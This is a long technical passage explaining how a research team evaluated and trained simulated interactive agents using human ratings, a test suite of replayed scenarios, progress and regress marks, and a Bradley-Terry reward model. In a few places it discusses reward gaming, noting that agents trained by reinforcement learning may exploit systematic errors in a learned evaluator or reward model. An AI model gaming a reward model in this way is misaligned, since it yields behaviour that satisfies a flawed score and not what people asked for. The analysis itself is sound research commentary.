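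This method slightly inflates the raters' scores, because the team compares each rater with a majority that includes the rater's own verdict. Three raters who tossed coins would each match the majority 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy is a more demanding measure. The team calculated it by averaging the share of successes that raters recognised and the share of failures that they recognised. A rater who approved everything would score 50%, however many of the episodes were successes. By this measure, individual raters scored 87% to 88% on human episodes and 84% to 90% on the agents' episodes.

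Raters disagreed for two reasons, which the team did not try to separate. They can misread an instruction or stop paying attention, or they can disagree in good faith about whether a toy is close enough to a chair to be "near" it. Collecting more verdicts per episode removes most errors of attention. It does not settle what "near" means, but it shows which interpretation most raters favor.

### Live play

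In live play, or interactive evaluation, a person plays the setter in real time while the agent plays the solver. For the Playroom agents, setters played as they had during data collection, and other people judged the recordings with the same interface as before. The team collected 27,895 judged episodes across four agents.

The agents ranked in the same order in live play as with replayed setters, and their scores were nearly the same. The best agent scored 59.0% (±1.1 points) in live play and 57.0% (±0.9 points) with a replayed setter. The difference is small but probably real, and the team suggested that it may arise because a live setter can step out of the agent's way. The close match shows that replaying the setter's actions distorts the test very little. It is not an independent check on the raters' verdicts, because raters judged both sets of recordings in the same way.

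From 2021 on, the team used the setters' own verdicts. The person who made up a request knows best what it meant, but live play takes a lot of people's time. The team used an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or about 183 hours.

Scores also differed from one setter to another and, for the same setter, from one session to the next. Setters gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which narrowed the measured gap between weak agents and strong ones. And because no two agents faced the same requests, a researcher could not tell how much of a difference of a few points came from the agents themselves.

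### A network that predicts the verdicts

In 2020 the team also tried to automate the rating by training a neural network, the evaluation model, to predict from a recording whether people would judge the attempt a success. Such a model could filter out poor demonstrations, compare versions of an agent overnight and, if accurate enough, provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

The model for instructions such as "lift the duck" receives 32 frames, spaced evenly from the moment of the instruction to the end of the episode, and the words of the instruction. A standard image network turns each frame into a list of 512 numbers, a transformer combines the frames with the words, and the output is ŷ, the estimated probability of success. With y = 1 for an episode that most raters approved and y = 0 for any other, the loss is

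−[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

The training examples all came from episodes between two people, and 93.27% of those were successes. On that mixture, a model that ignored the video and always predicted a 93% chance of success would have an average loss of only 0.25, so training would give it little pressure to learn anything. The team therefore filled each training batch with equal numbers of successes and failures, which raises the loss for always predicting 93% to 1.38, twice the loss for always predicting 50%.

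The team still had few failures to learn from, so it created more by applying the agents' language-matching loss to whole successful episodes. This loss raised the validation score by 3.4%, and the team considered it crucial.

The team trained the model only on human episodes but also used judgments of agents to choose among its designs. The validation score was a weighted average of balanced accuracy, with half the weight on human episodes and a quarter on each of two earlier agents, one weak and one strong. The test on agents is therefore slightly less independent than it would be if the team had chosen the design using human episodes alone.

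The model reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% on human episodes but only 62.5% on the best agent's episodes, where guessing gives 50%. Additional human raters scored 90.2% on a mixture of human and agent recordings. Yet the success rates the model predicted closely matched the actual rates over a wide range of agents, with an R² of 0.923 and a trend line close to one-to-one. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so its maximum is 1.

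A similar model for questions did worse. It ranked the agents in nearly the right order but overestimated their success, probably because people had rarely answered questions wrongly, which left too few failures to learn from.

### Good averages from poor verdicts

The evaluation model could judge agents well and episodes badly because its errors partly cancel. If an agent's true success rate is p, and the model recognises a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures, then

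predicted success rate = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − f)

If the model correctly labels 70% of successes (s = 0.70) and 55% of failures (f = 0.55), its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. For an agent that succeeds 57% of the time, it would predict a success rate of 59%, even though it would mislabel about 36% of individual episodes. The predicted rate is close because the errors nearly cancel out, with 17% of all episodes being successes labelled as failures and 19% being failures labelled as successes.

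Cancellation explains only part of the result. With the same s and f, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would get a predicted rate of 50%, and the trend line across agents would be much flatter than the one the team found. The model must therefore have recognised the failures of weak agents far more reliably than those of the best one. This is plausible because a weak agent may never go near the object, while the best agent often came close to doing what the setter asked. The R² was also calculated across a range from almost random agents to people, which even a rough judge would rank correctly.

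Reinforcement learning depends on comparing attempts by the same agent, the task the model did worst, and for a good agent many of those attempts are near misses. In the illustration, a verdict of "success" raises the probability that the agent really succeeded from 57% to only 67%. A network's errors also tend to be systematic, so reinforcement learning would train the agent to produce whatever behaviour the model wrongly approves. Ibarz and colleagues had seen this happen in Atari games. A learning algorithm could average out random errors over many episodes, though it would learn more slowly.

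In the human training data, the setter ended the episode soon after the solver succeeded, so success nearly always came in the last frames. The agents' recordings with a replayed setter ran for a fixed two minutes, and success often came much earlier. To counter this mismatch, the team trained a variant that also had to predict when success occurred. Its validation score was 75.8%, against 76.1% for the main model. The team did not try training agents directly against such a model in 2020, but named it as future work.

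### The Standardised Test Suite

By 2022 the team needed a test that was faster than live play but still relied on human judgment. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) described the Standardised Test Suite (STS), a fixed set of recorded situations in which every agent takes over from a person. Each agent faces the same requests in the same rooms, which live play could not guarantee.

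Researchers can choose the situations, which the team calls scenarios, by starting from the skills they want to test and searching the recordings for examples. This covers everything they care about, but the suite may drift away from what people ask for in live play. They can also start from the recordings, for example by taking episodes that setters marked as failures. This is quick and keeps the suite close to live play, but the researchers can sort the scenarios only by what the data happen to record. The team combined the two methods. It defined 16 categories, most of them close to the prompts used in live play, and searched a month of recordings between two people for ten scenarios in each. None of these recordings had been used for training. The team picked easy, moderate and hard scenarios so that the suite could distinguish among weak agents as well as among strong ones.

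Each test begins by replaying part of the original episode. The program puts the house in its recorded state and forces the agent to repeat what the human solver did, while the agent receives the same images and messages the solver received. At a chosen moment, such as when the setter finishes giving the instruction, the agent takes over and acts for a fixed time. Because the agent samples its actions, the team has it continue each of the 160 scenarios ten times, for a total of 1,600 continuations per agent.

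Raters watch the videos and place one marker on each, at the first moment of success or failure, whichever comes first. In one scenario the setter asked the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched it against a cushion. The second agent failed, but its video shows that it had understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not the relation between them, which a score alone would not show.

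An agent's score is the percentage of its continuations that raters mark as successes. The team could also break the score down by category and use the markers' times to compare how quickly agents succeeded. The ten attempts at each scenario show how consistent an agent is. An agent can raise its overall percentage by guessing. One without vision did reasonably well on questions, many of which have only a few possible answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions. The team left a score that penalises guessing for later work.

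### Speed and agreement with live play

Testing an agent with the suite took less than a sixth of the human hours that live play did. If live play took 183 hours per agent, the suite took about 30, or roughly a minute for each continuation. In practice, the team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer raters, and over 500 agents in all. The team could also test agents that were too slow to keep up with a person. Many of the larger agents ran at about half of real time, and the largest, with 165 million parameters, was too slow to test in live play at all.

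To compare the cheaper measures, the team ranked its agents by each of them and by live play, and calculated how similar the rankings were. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With five agents, ρ falls to 0.8 if two pairs of neighbours have swapped places, and to 0.5 if the best and third-best agents have swapped and so have the last two.

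The suite's correlation with live play was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the scripted probe tasks and 0.46 for the log-probabilities. The order is convincing because it is what we would expect from each measure's weaknesses, but the sizes of the correlations are less certain. The p-values the team reports for the two automatic measures imply about 19 agents. If the suite's figure is based on the same number, its plausible range is about 0.54 to 0.93, which overlaps widely with the probe tasks' range of about 0.23 to 0.86.

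The suite also had a built-in advantage, because the team drew its scenarios from the same kinds of prompt that setters used in live play. The team notes that keeping only the scenarios that agree best with live play could raise the correlation further. The reduced suite would then need to be tested on agents not used in the selection, because it would otherwise fit the chance behaviour of one set of agents. The team could not check the suite's results for the largest agent, because nobody could play with it live.

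The suite reduces random variation because its scenarios stay the same from one agent to the next, unlike live requests, and because the team can easily average over more continuations or more raters. With 1,600 independent continuations, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 1.25 points. However, continuations of the same scenario are not fully independent. If an agent always succeeded in some scenarios and always failed in others, the ten repetitions of each would add no information, and the score would have a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate of the agent's ability on new scenarios. This affects comparisons between agents less, because they all face the same 160 scenarios.

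Raters made mistakes here too. The team regularly mixed in reference episodes with known answers, and raters judged these with close to 90% balanced accuracy, which the team considered high enough to add little variance. Rater errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. If raters misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, two agents with true success rates of 50% and 60% would score 50% and 58%. The agents' order would not change as long as raters had the same error rates for both.

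### What people's own score reveals

The average person scored about 73% on the suite, although experienced players could complete the tasks nearly every time. To find out why, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. The player was at fault in 59 of them: 25 had not tried, 19 had been clumsy or inattentive, 13 had run out of time and two had lost control of the avatar.

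The other 41 were due to the judging. In 11, raters mistakenly marked a success as a failure. In 15 they were strict, for example rejecting a row of potted plants because one lay on its side, or penalising a solver for typing an unnecessary message. In the remaining 15 the player's answer was ambiguous, often because people disagree about shades of pink or because some of the objects to be counted were out of sight. If all 41 deserved to pass, the average person's score would rise from 73% to about 84%. The review did not look for failures that raters marked as successes, so the true figure could be lower than 84%.

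The average human score on the suite partly reflects people who did not try and raters who were sometimes pedantic. The team reported that its agents had roughly matched this average and stressed that both people and agents could in principle score 100%.

### Where the suite stops

The suite's largest gap is conversation. After the agent takes over, the original setter's recorded actions would no longer make sense, so the program makes the setter stand still and say nothing. The suite therefore cannot test whether an agent can ask a clarifying question and use the answer, or hand an object to the setter. The team could split a dialogue into several scenarios and test the agent's next reply in each, but every scenario would start from a conversation that a competent person had kept on track, so an agent that could not have got that far by itself might still do well. The team suggested having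 a trained agent play the setter, which would let the setter react, but that agent would make mistakes of its own.

The method also depends on restoring a recorded situation exactly, which took considerable engineering even in the simulator and is probably impossible with a physical robot. Other researchers could not run the suite because DeepMind had not released the environment, the data or the rating tools, though they could build their own with the same design.

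A fixed set of scenarios also becomes less useful as agents improve. If agents go from 40% to 60% by mastering the easy and moderate scenarios, their scores may then stall because the remaining scenarios are much harder, even while the agents continue to improve in ways the suite does not measure. The team planned to add scenarios in numbered versions, so that it could still compare new agents with old ones on the earlier sets. It was also exploring models that would predict the raters' verdicts on existing scenarios. This is easier than the 2020 evaluation model's task, because every new video shows a familiar room and a familiar request.

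For its reinforcement learning experiments later in 2022, the team replaced the original scenarios with 162 harder ones. These were drawn at random from episodes in which the team had told human setters to make requests they expected the agent to fail. Raters again judged ten continuations of each scenario, and the final test was still live play, judged by the setter.

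## Marking progress and regress in recorded episodes, 2022

The Standardised Test Suite could rank agents, but one verdict per attempt is too little feedback to train an agent efficiently. In 2022 the team therefore asked raters to go through recorded episodes and click on the moments when the solver got closer to what the setter wanted or further from it. Each click recorded a positive mark for progress or a negative mark for regress.

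### Why the team did not compare whole episodes

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why the team gave up the usual method of asking raters to choose between two pieces of behaviour. Two free-form episodes rarely have the same house, conversation or request. In one episode, the agent might fetch a pillow and miscount the chairs, while in another it might build half a tower and name a colour correctly. A rater would have no common standard for choosing between them, and the choice would not show which of the four attempts had decided it.

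Christiano and colleagues had largely avoided the problem by using clips so short that contractors needed only three to five seconds per answer. They found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and that beyond a certain length the judging time grew in proportion to the clip. Comparing two five-minute episodes would take ten minutes of viewing at normal speed and yield at most one bit of information. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the same trade-off, in which people find whole runs easier to judge than single actions because they can see the outcome, but the feedback is very sparse.

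One remedy would be to recreate the same house, have a person attempt the same interaction twice while the agent acts differently each time, and compare the results. The team objected that outside a simulator it is hard to put everything back where it was, and that long interactions can diverge even from an identical start. If the agent puts a ball in the box in one episode and asks which ball the setter means in the other, the setter replies differently, and a few requests later the two episodes have little in common.

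The first objection is weak in the Playhouse, because the team could already restore a recorded scene and have an agent continue it ten times. Raters could have chosen the better of two such continuations, at least for short requests that need no reply from the setter. The team reported no such experiment, so its case against comparisons rests on the argument and on its experience with the raters.

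The team had people compare moments within a single episode, which share the same house and earlier conversation. If a rater marks a moment as progress, the team assumes the rater prefers the situation after it to the situation before it. If the rater marks it as regress, the team assumes the reverse. The reward model learns from these preferences.

### What raters saw and what they marked

Raters watched video from the solver's point of view, shown next to the dialogue, and moved the mouse left and right to scan through the episode. They could look ahead to see how an action turned out before judging it, then go back and mark the exact moment. This avoids having to guess how delayed each signal was, as COACH did with live feedback.

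The instructions told raters to give a positive mark when the solver completed the request or did something that brought it closer to completing it. A negative mark was for clear mistakes and for anything irrelevant to the request. The team illustrated this with the request to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom:

| What the solver does | Mark |
|---|---|
| Picks up the orange duck | Positive |
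| Moves into the bedroom | Positive |
| Places the duck on the shelf | Positive |
| Picks up something other than an orange duck | Negative |
| Wanders into a room other than the bedroom | Negative |
| Puts the duck somewhere other than the shelf | Negative |
| Says random words unrelated to the request | Negative |
| Knocks over other objects | Negative |

The examples leave much to the rater's judgment. If the duck is in the living room, the solver has to go there first, but a rater who followed the table literally would penalise it for doing so. Moving into the bedroom is progress if the solver is carrying the duck, but much less clearly so if it has left the duck behind.

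Raters marked each thing the solver said. If the setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room and there is one, "No" gets a negative mark and "Yes" a positive one. A solver that corrects itself therefore gets credit for the second answer, whereas the raters of 2020 counted only the first. If the setter asks for the ball to go in the box and the solver asks whether that means the white ball or the red one, the question gets a positive mark because it is relevant. If the setter then chooses the red ball and the solver replies "Three beds", the reply gets a negative mark. The test suite could not cover such exchanges, but raters could reward a good clarifying question in a recording of live play.

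### Three kinds of episode

The team drew the episodes from three sources. The first was recordings of two people playing together, in which raters mostly saw long stretches of competent behaviour. In the second, a person set tasks for an agent trained by imitation, so the episodes show what the agent itself tends to do, including mistakes that no human solver would make. The setters worked from 25 prompts, 15 for instructions and 10 for questions, and ten modifiers, such as using words like "not" or avoiding the words "bed", "door" and "window".

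The third group added a second person, the co-pilot, who saw what the agent saw. When the agent was clearly failing, the co-pilot took over the avatar, finished the task and handed control back. During a takeover, the program blocked the agent's own actions and fed it the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own, so that its memory still matched what the avatar had done. The program also recorded who was in control and when, which showed the team where agents failed and gave them scenarios for the test suite.

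Takeover episodes suit this kind of feedback particularly well because they show a failure and its correction in the same house, for the same request, a few seconds apart. This is close to the controlled comparison that the team could not get from separate episodes. After a takeover, however, only a person succeeds, so a network could learn to reward movements that look human instead of task completion. Episodes in which the agent succeeds by itself counter this risk, but the team did not report how many episodes came from each source.

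The takeovers took a lot of labor because each agent needed two people. Cabi and colleagues had already let an operator take over their robot arm at any time to correct particular failures. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots. One walked the floor, reset the scenes and called for takeovers, and the other carried them out by remote control.

### Five million marks

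The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. A five-minute episode has room for about four requests, so each request received three or four marks. The episodes add up to about 3.5 years of video. On average, 1.2 raters marked each episode, so watching them all at normal speed would have taken the raters about 36,500 hours, although they could skip ahead. DeepMind says the whole project collected more than 25 years of interaction. If both totals count each episode once, raters marked at most about a seventh of the interaction.

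Christiano's group had used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game, or about five hours of work. The Playhouse team collected more than 900 times as many judgments. But each Atari reward model had to recognise progress in only one game, while the Playhouse model had to judge progress on whatever the setters asked.

### Six raters and a tissue roll

In one published example, a setter asked the agent to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. Raters gave positive marks when the agent picked it up and when it placed the roll correctly, and negative marks for actions such as dropping it on the floor. A rater judging only the result would have recorded a success and left out the drop. If the agent had given up after dropping the roll, that rater would have recorded a failure, with no credit for picking it up.

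The marks show that holding the roll is better than not having picked it up, and that dropping it is worse than holding it, but not whether a roll on the bathroom floor is better or worse than one the agent has never touched. A rater could hardly judge that without knowing how far the floor is from the roll's original place.

In the main text, the request is to put the roll "on" the bathtub, but in the figure caption, it is "in" the bathtub. A roll balanced on the rim would satisfy the first version but arguably not the second. Raters had to judge such cases from a few typed words.

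Six people rated this episode, but the average was 1.2 ratings per episode, so at most a fifth of the episodes had more than one.

### Marks compared with scores and side-by-side choices

The marks combine parts of two older methods, scoring and side-by-side comparison. The rater watches one episode, as in scoring, but only has to decide whether a moment was good or bad, which avoids the inconsistent scales of the curves that Cabi's annotators drew. The result is a preference, as in side-by-side comparison, but nobody has to find two comparable episodes.

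Raters who mark episodes also do not have to judge everything. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) points out that in complex situations people may find it difficult to give fine-grained feedback on any particular part of the behaviour. The Playhouse raters could skip the parts they had no opinion about and mark only what the team called "conspicuous" progress or mistakes. In Christiano's system, the algorithm chose the clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, although this made the results worse on some tasks. Raters who choose for themselves will tend to find the important moments, but they do not know where the reward model is uncertain.

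The drawback is that marks do not compare one episode with another. If one agent brings the cup by the shortest route and another takes a slightly longer one, both may receive the same positive marks, though a person watching the two side by side would probably prefer the first.

Later work on robots gives some support for judging moments instead of whole runs. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with different kinds of labels and used each to teach a simulated robot arm four tasks. All the models first learned from successful runs, on the assumption that progress rises steadily with time. Adding preferences between whole runs left the robot's success rate, averaged over training, almost unchanged at 19.4%, compared with 19.6% without them. Adding comparisons within a run, such as a label that the moment after the robot drops a cup is worse than the moment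 before, raised it to 36.7%. This is indirect evidence for the Playhouse, because the experiment used only four tasks and a different training method. The within-run comparisons gave the direction of a change but not its size. A model that continued training on them alone ordered moments correctly most often, but its scores hardly varied during a run, and the robot learned less from it than from a model that kept learning from successful runs as well.

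### What raters may get wrong

The team worried most that people find local judgments easier than long-term ones. A rater can see at once that the solver has picked up the wrong object. It is harder to see that the solver picked it up to clear a space for the right one. The rules also count knocking other objects aside as a mistake. Looking ahead in the recording helps only if the solver completes the task. If raters often mark such detours as regress, the trained agent may avoid them even when they are the only way to reach the goal.

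*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of reward models for robots, gives a more general reason to expect errors. Progress is harder to judge than success because it depends on what happened before, which a single picture doesn't show. An empty-handed solver in the middle of a room may have just started or just finished.

The negative marks also cover both undoing progress and failing to make any, so a Playhouse solver that wanders into the wrong room gets the same mark as one that drops the duck. Nie and colleagues separate the two. In their rules, a failed attempt to grasp an object counts as a regression only if the robot already had hold of it, and a robot that wastes time has merely stalled. An unmarked stretch is ambiguous too, since it can mean that nothing important happened or that the rater missed something. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed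 that ambiguity by having people label the change between two moments of a robot video as progressing, regressing or stagnant. Its annotators labeled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to mark the boundaries between stages of the task, so an explicit third label need not make the work slow.

Most episodes had only one rater, so the team could not remove mistakes by majority vote, as it had with some verdicts in 2020. If each rater gave the wrong sign to one mark in ten, the majority of three independent raters would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, but the rating would take three times as much work. For training a network, it may well be better to use that work to rate three times as many episodes, because random mistakes partly cancel out over millions of marks. Mistakes that most raters share do not cancel out, and a second rater would not reveal them either.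 The team published no measure of how often raters agreed on marks, so the size of either kind of error is unknown.

Finally, every mark counts the same. If an agent earns three positive marks for stacking three blocks and then one negative mark for knocking the tower over, the total is plus two, although the blocks are back on the floor. Requests with many visible steps also get more marks than requests with one.

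*ACAP* (2026), which uses marks to test robots but not to train them, shows one way round this. Annotators mark when a robot first reaches each milestone, and a written guide for the task gives each milestone a value. When the robot has to put four flowers in a vase, each flower is worth 25%. Only the first time counts, so a robot cannot earn credit twice by taking a flower out and putting it back. But somebody has to write a guide for each task, which is impractical when setters make up their own tasks.

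## The reward model: preferences between moments of one episode

By 2022 the team had more than five million marks, but reinforcement learning needs a score for whatever a new agent does in a new episode. To produce these scores, the team used the marks to train a neural network it called the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model. The network assigns a utility, U, to an episode up to a given moment, and it learned to give higher utilities to the moments that raters preferred. The term "inter-temporal" comes from economics, where it describes choices between outcomes at different times, such as a small payment now and a larger one next year.

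The utility at time t depends on everything the solver has seen and read since the episode began. If the current picture shows a duck on a shelf, the solver may have put it there as the setter asked, or the duck may have been there from the start. Only the earlier pictures and the setter's request can distinguish the two cases.

### Four rules for pairs of moments

The appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the training procedure as pseudocode. The program takes an episode with its marks and goes through every pair of times t₁ and t₂, where t₂ is the later one. It computes the utilities U₁ and U₂, and the marks between the two times determine the loss:

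| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln sigmoid(U₂ − U₁) | Raises the later moment above the earlier one |
| Only negative | −ln sigmoid(U₁ − U₂) | Lowers the later moment below the earlier one |
| None | C × (U₂ − U₁)² | Pulls the two utilities together |
| Both kinds | No loss | None |

The losses for positive and negative marks are the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with two moments taking the place of two options.

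The rule for unmarked stretches appears only in the pseudocode. With 14 marks in five minutes, the marks are about 20 seconds apart, and without this rule the utility could change arbitrarily between them. The squared difference penalizes any change in an unmarked stretch, and the constant C, whose value the paper does not give, sets the strength of the penalty. The rule treats every unmarked stretch as one in which nothing important happened.

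The program skips pairs with both positive and negative marks between them because the marks do not show whether the gains outweigh the losses. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* warns that a set of comparisons may not fit any single score, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Skipping these pairs also prevents this problem within one rater's marks on one episode, because the remaining pairs all agree with a utility that goes up by 1 at each positive mark, down by 1 at each negative mark and stays level in between. Raters can still contradict one another, or themselves in another episode.

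The network computes the utility only once for each moment, so comparing every pair adds only subtractions. At the agent's rate of 3.75 observations a second, a five-minute episode has 1,125 moments and more than 630,000 pairs.

### A worked example

Suppose a setter asks for a tissue roll to be put on the bathtub. The solver picks up the roll after 10 seconds and carries it into the bathroom after 20, and the rater gives each event a positive mark. After 30 seconds the solver drops the roll on the floor and gets a negative mark. Partway through training, the network gives the episode a utility of 0 at 5 seconds, 1.2 at 15, 2.0 at 25 and 1.5 at 35. These four moments make six pairs:

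| Times (seconds) | Marks between them | Change in U | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | One positive | +1.2 | 0.26 |
| 5 and 25 | Two positive | +2.0 | 0.13 |
| 15 and 25 | One positive | +0.8 | 0.37 |
| 25 and 35 | One negative | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| 5 and 35 | Two positive, one negative | +1.5 | None |
| 15 and 35 | One positive, one negative | +0.3 | None |

For the pair at 5 and 15 seconds, the rater preferred the later moment. The utility rises by 1.2, so the model gives that preference a probability of 77% (the sigmoid of 1.2), and the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. For the pair at 25 and 35 seconds, the rater preferred the earlier moment. The utility correctly falls, but only by 0.5, so the model gives that preference a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

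Between the moments at 15 and 35 seconds, the rater made a positive mark at 20 seconds and a negative mark at 30. At 15 seconds the solver is holding the roll outside the bathroom, and at 35 seconds the roll is on the bathroom floor. The rater never compared these two situations, so the program drops the pair. The model currently scores the later moment 0.3 higher, and nothing in this episode shows whether that is right.

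The correction for each pair moves its two utilities apart by 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct order. The pair at 25 and 35 seconds had a probability of 62%, so its correction is 0.38, while the pair at 5 and 25 seconds had a probability of 88%, so its correction is only 0.12. Summed over all four pairs, the corrections are +0.81 for the utility at 25 seconds, −0.38 at 35 seconds, −0.35 at 5 seconds and −0.08 at 15 seconds. The next training step therefore raises the peak just before the drop and lowers the utilities on either side of it.

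The program would also compare unmarked pairs, which the table leaves out, such as 11 and 19 seconds, when the solver is walking with the roll. If the utility rose from 1.0 to 1.4 over that time, the loss would be 0.16 times C. Training would flatten this rise and move it towards the marks at 10 and 20 seconds. The utility that fits the marks best therefore stays level while the solver walks and steps up or down at the moments that raters marked.

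### The equation in the main text

The main text of the paper prints the loss as an equation that does not match the pseudocode. If t′ is the moment the rater preferred and t is the other one, the equation reads

L = ln sigmoid(U(t) − U(t′))

whereas the pseudocode gives

L = −ln sigmoid(U(t′) − U(t))

Minimising the printed equation would still raise U for the preferred moment, but it would push hardest on the pairs the model already ordered correctly. If U(t′) is 3 higher than U(t), the printed equation pushes the two apart with a strength of 0.95, and the pseudocode with a strength of 0.05. If U(t′) is 3 lower, the strengths are swapped. The printed loss also has no lower limit, so training would keep widening the gap at almost full strength. Maximising the printed equation, as one normally would with a log-probability, would instead raise U for the moment the rater liked less.

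Compared with the pseudocode's loss, the printed equation swaps the two utilities and lacks a minus sign. This is probably a notation error, because the pseudocode uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss and matches the team's written description. The equation also has no term for unmarked stretches.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

As in any Bradley-Terry model, the zero point is arbitrary, and here it can differ between episodes. A utility of 5 in one house and 3 in another does not show that the first solver did better. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, that Bradley-Terry utilities are meaningful only for ordering items like those compared in training. For the IBT model, those items are moments of one episode. The arbitrary zero point does no harm in training, because the team rewarded agents for changes in utility.

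The height of the steps causes more difficulty. The Bradley-Terry formula derives the gap between two utilities from how often people choose each option, but raters usually marked an event only once, and a single mark shows only the direction of the gap. The loss is 0.127 for a gap of 2 in the right direction, 0.018 for a gap of 4 and 0.002 for a gap of 6, so a larger gap always lowers the loss slightly.

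The gap is limited because raters do not always mark similar events the same way. If they mark a kind of event as progress 90% of the time and as regress 10%, the loss is lowest when the utility rises by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If they agree 99% of the time, the best rise is about 4.6. The size of the rise therefore measures how consistently raters mark that kind of event, not how much the solver achieved. Picking up the right duck could raise the utility as much as finishing the task, or more if raters disagree about whether the duck ended up close enough to the chair.

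Later researchers have tried to recover the strength of a preference as well as its direction. *ResponseRank* (2025) estimates strength from response times, assuming that people answer quickly when their preference is strong. The Playhouse raters scanned backwards and forwards through each recording, so the time they took to place a mark would probably have been harder to interpret.

Cabi and colleagues trained their robot arm's reward model with a ranking loss that dropped to zero once the gap between two scores reached 0.1, so the loss did not push gaps to keep growing. A second loss, with ten times the weight, required scores of at least 0.9 for frames that the annotator's curve showed as successful and at most 0.7 for all others. A score of 0.9 therefore meant that the robot had finished. The IBT model has no such threshold, so a high utility does not show whether the solver has finished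 the request or only started well.

The skipped pairs leave another gap. For example, a solver might stack three blocks and then knock the tower over. The IBT loss only requires the utility to fall when the tower does, and the program skips every pair of moments with both the stacking and the collapse between them, so the utility after the collapse could be higher or lower than at the start. A rater could have settled this by comparing the two moments directly, but the interface collected only marks.

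As a rough calculation, if an episode had 14 evenly spaced marks, each as likely to be positive as negative, about 70% of pairs of moments would have both kinds of mark between them and 7% would have none. The program would skip both groups. The other 23% would give the network a preference to learn, and about four-fifths of those preferences would compare moments with only one or two marks between them. If nine in ten marks were positive, as might happen in recordings of two people, about 58% of pairs would be usable. For an agent that often makes mistakes, the model therefore learns mostly from moments that are close together, which adds to the team's worry that raters' judgments are short-sighted.

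These gaps are partly a general feature of learning rewards from people. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions can often fit the data equally well, however much data people provide. Even so, if people compare whole episodes and can see everything relevant, unlimited comparisons determine the difference in total reward between any two episodes, which is enough to find the best policy (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024).

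That guarantee does not extend to the IBT model, because raters never compared one episode with another. When raters give a quick attempt and a slow one the same marks, reinforcement learning still ranks the two by their total rises in utility, and that ranking depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### A copy of the agent with one more output

The team built the reward model by adding a small network to the agent's own network. The added network turns the output of the LSTM, the agent's memory, into a single number, the utility. By 2022 the agent's network had an eight-layer transformer and 71 million parameters, compared with about 57 million for MIA.

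The team initialised the reward model with weights from an agent already trained by behavioural cloning, so the model could recognise objects and follow instructions before training on any marks. They also kept the agent's action outputs and continued to train them. The total loss gave equal weight to the IBT loss on the marks, the cloning loss on recordings of two people, and the contrastive loss for matching pictures with language.

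The reward model is still trained to imitate people, although it does not need to choose actions. The team reports that the extra losses helped but gives no figures or explanation. One likely reason is that marks are rare. They fall on only about 1% of an episode's 1,125 moments, while the cloning loss trains the network at every step. To predict what a person will do next, the network also has to track what the setter asked and how much of it is left to do, which is much of what it needs to judge progress.

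Because the reward model and the agent share a network, the reward model starts with the agent's weaknesses. If cloning has not taught the agent to distinguish pink from red, for example, the reward model might reward the resulting mistakes. Raters' marks on those mistakes can correct the reward model, but only if there are enough of them. The paper does not compare this design with a reward model built on a different network.

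The model also has less information than the raters had, because they could look ahead in the recording, while the network computes the utility at each moment from the past alone. At the moment of a grasp, it cannot distinguish a solver that is clearing a space from one that has picked up the wrong object. It can at best learn how raters usually mark such grasps, most of which are probably mistakes.

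### False examples

A network trained on the marks alone might not make enough use of the request. Solvers in the recordings mostly try to do what the setter asked, so picking something up often gets a positive mark. The network could learn to raise the utility whenever the solver grasps an object, whether or not it is the right one.

To prevent this, the team created artificial examples of wrong behaviour. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, the program replaced either the setter's instruction or something the solver had said with an utterance from another episode in the same training batch. For example, if it replaced a request for a row of fruit with "how many chairs are there?", the solver's handling of the fruit no longer matched the instruction. With 364,690 marked episodes, this gives roughly 120,000 artificial examples in each pass through the data. The 2020 evaluation model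 had used a similar method because it had so few real failures to learn from.

The paper does not describe how the team marked the false examples. The simplest method would be to turn the positive marks into negative ones, since raters were told to count anything irrelevant to the request as regress. A substituted instruction can occasionally fit what the solver did, but the team says this almost never happened.

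False examples of this kind mainly teach the network to notice gross mismatches. Liang and colleagues observe that a changed instruction trains a model to check whether the behaviour belongs to the task, whereas a robot that puts the right object in the wrong place is doing the right task with one detail wrong. In the Playhouse, the reward model would mostly have to learn to tell the bedroom shelf from the living room shelf from the raters' negative marks on real mistakes. The recordings of agents contained plenty of mistakes, which is an advantage over the many robot datasets that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. The team did not report how the reward model performed without the false examples, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

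### What the reward model learned

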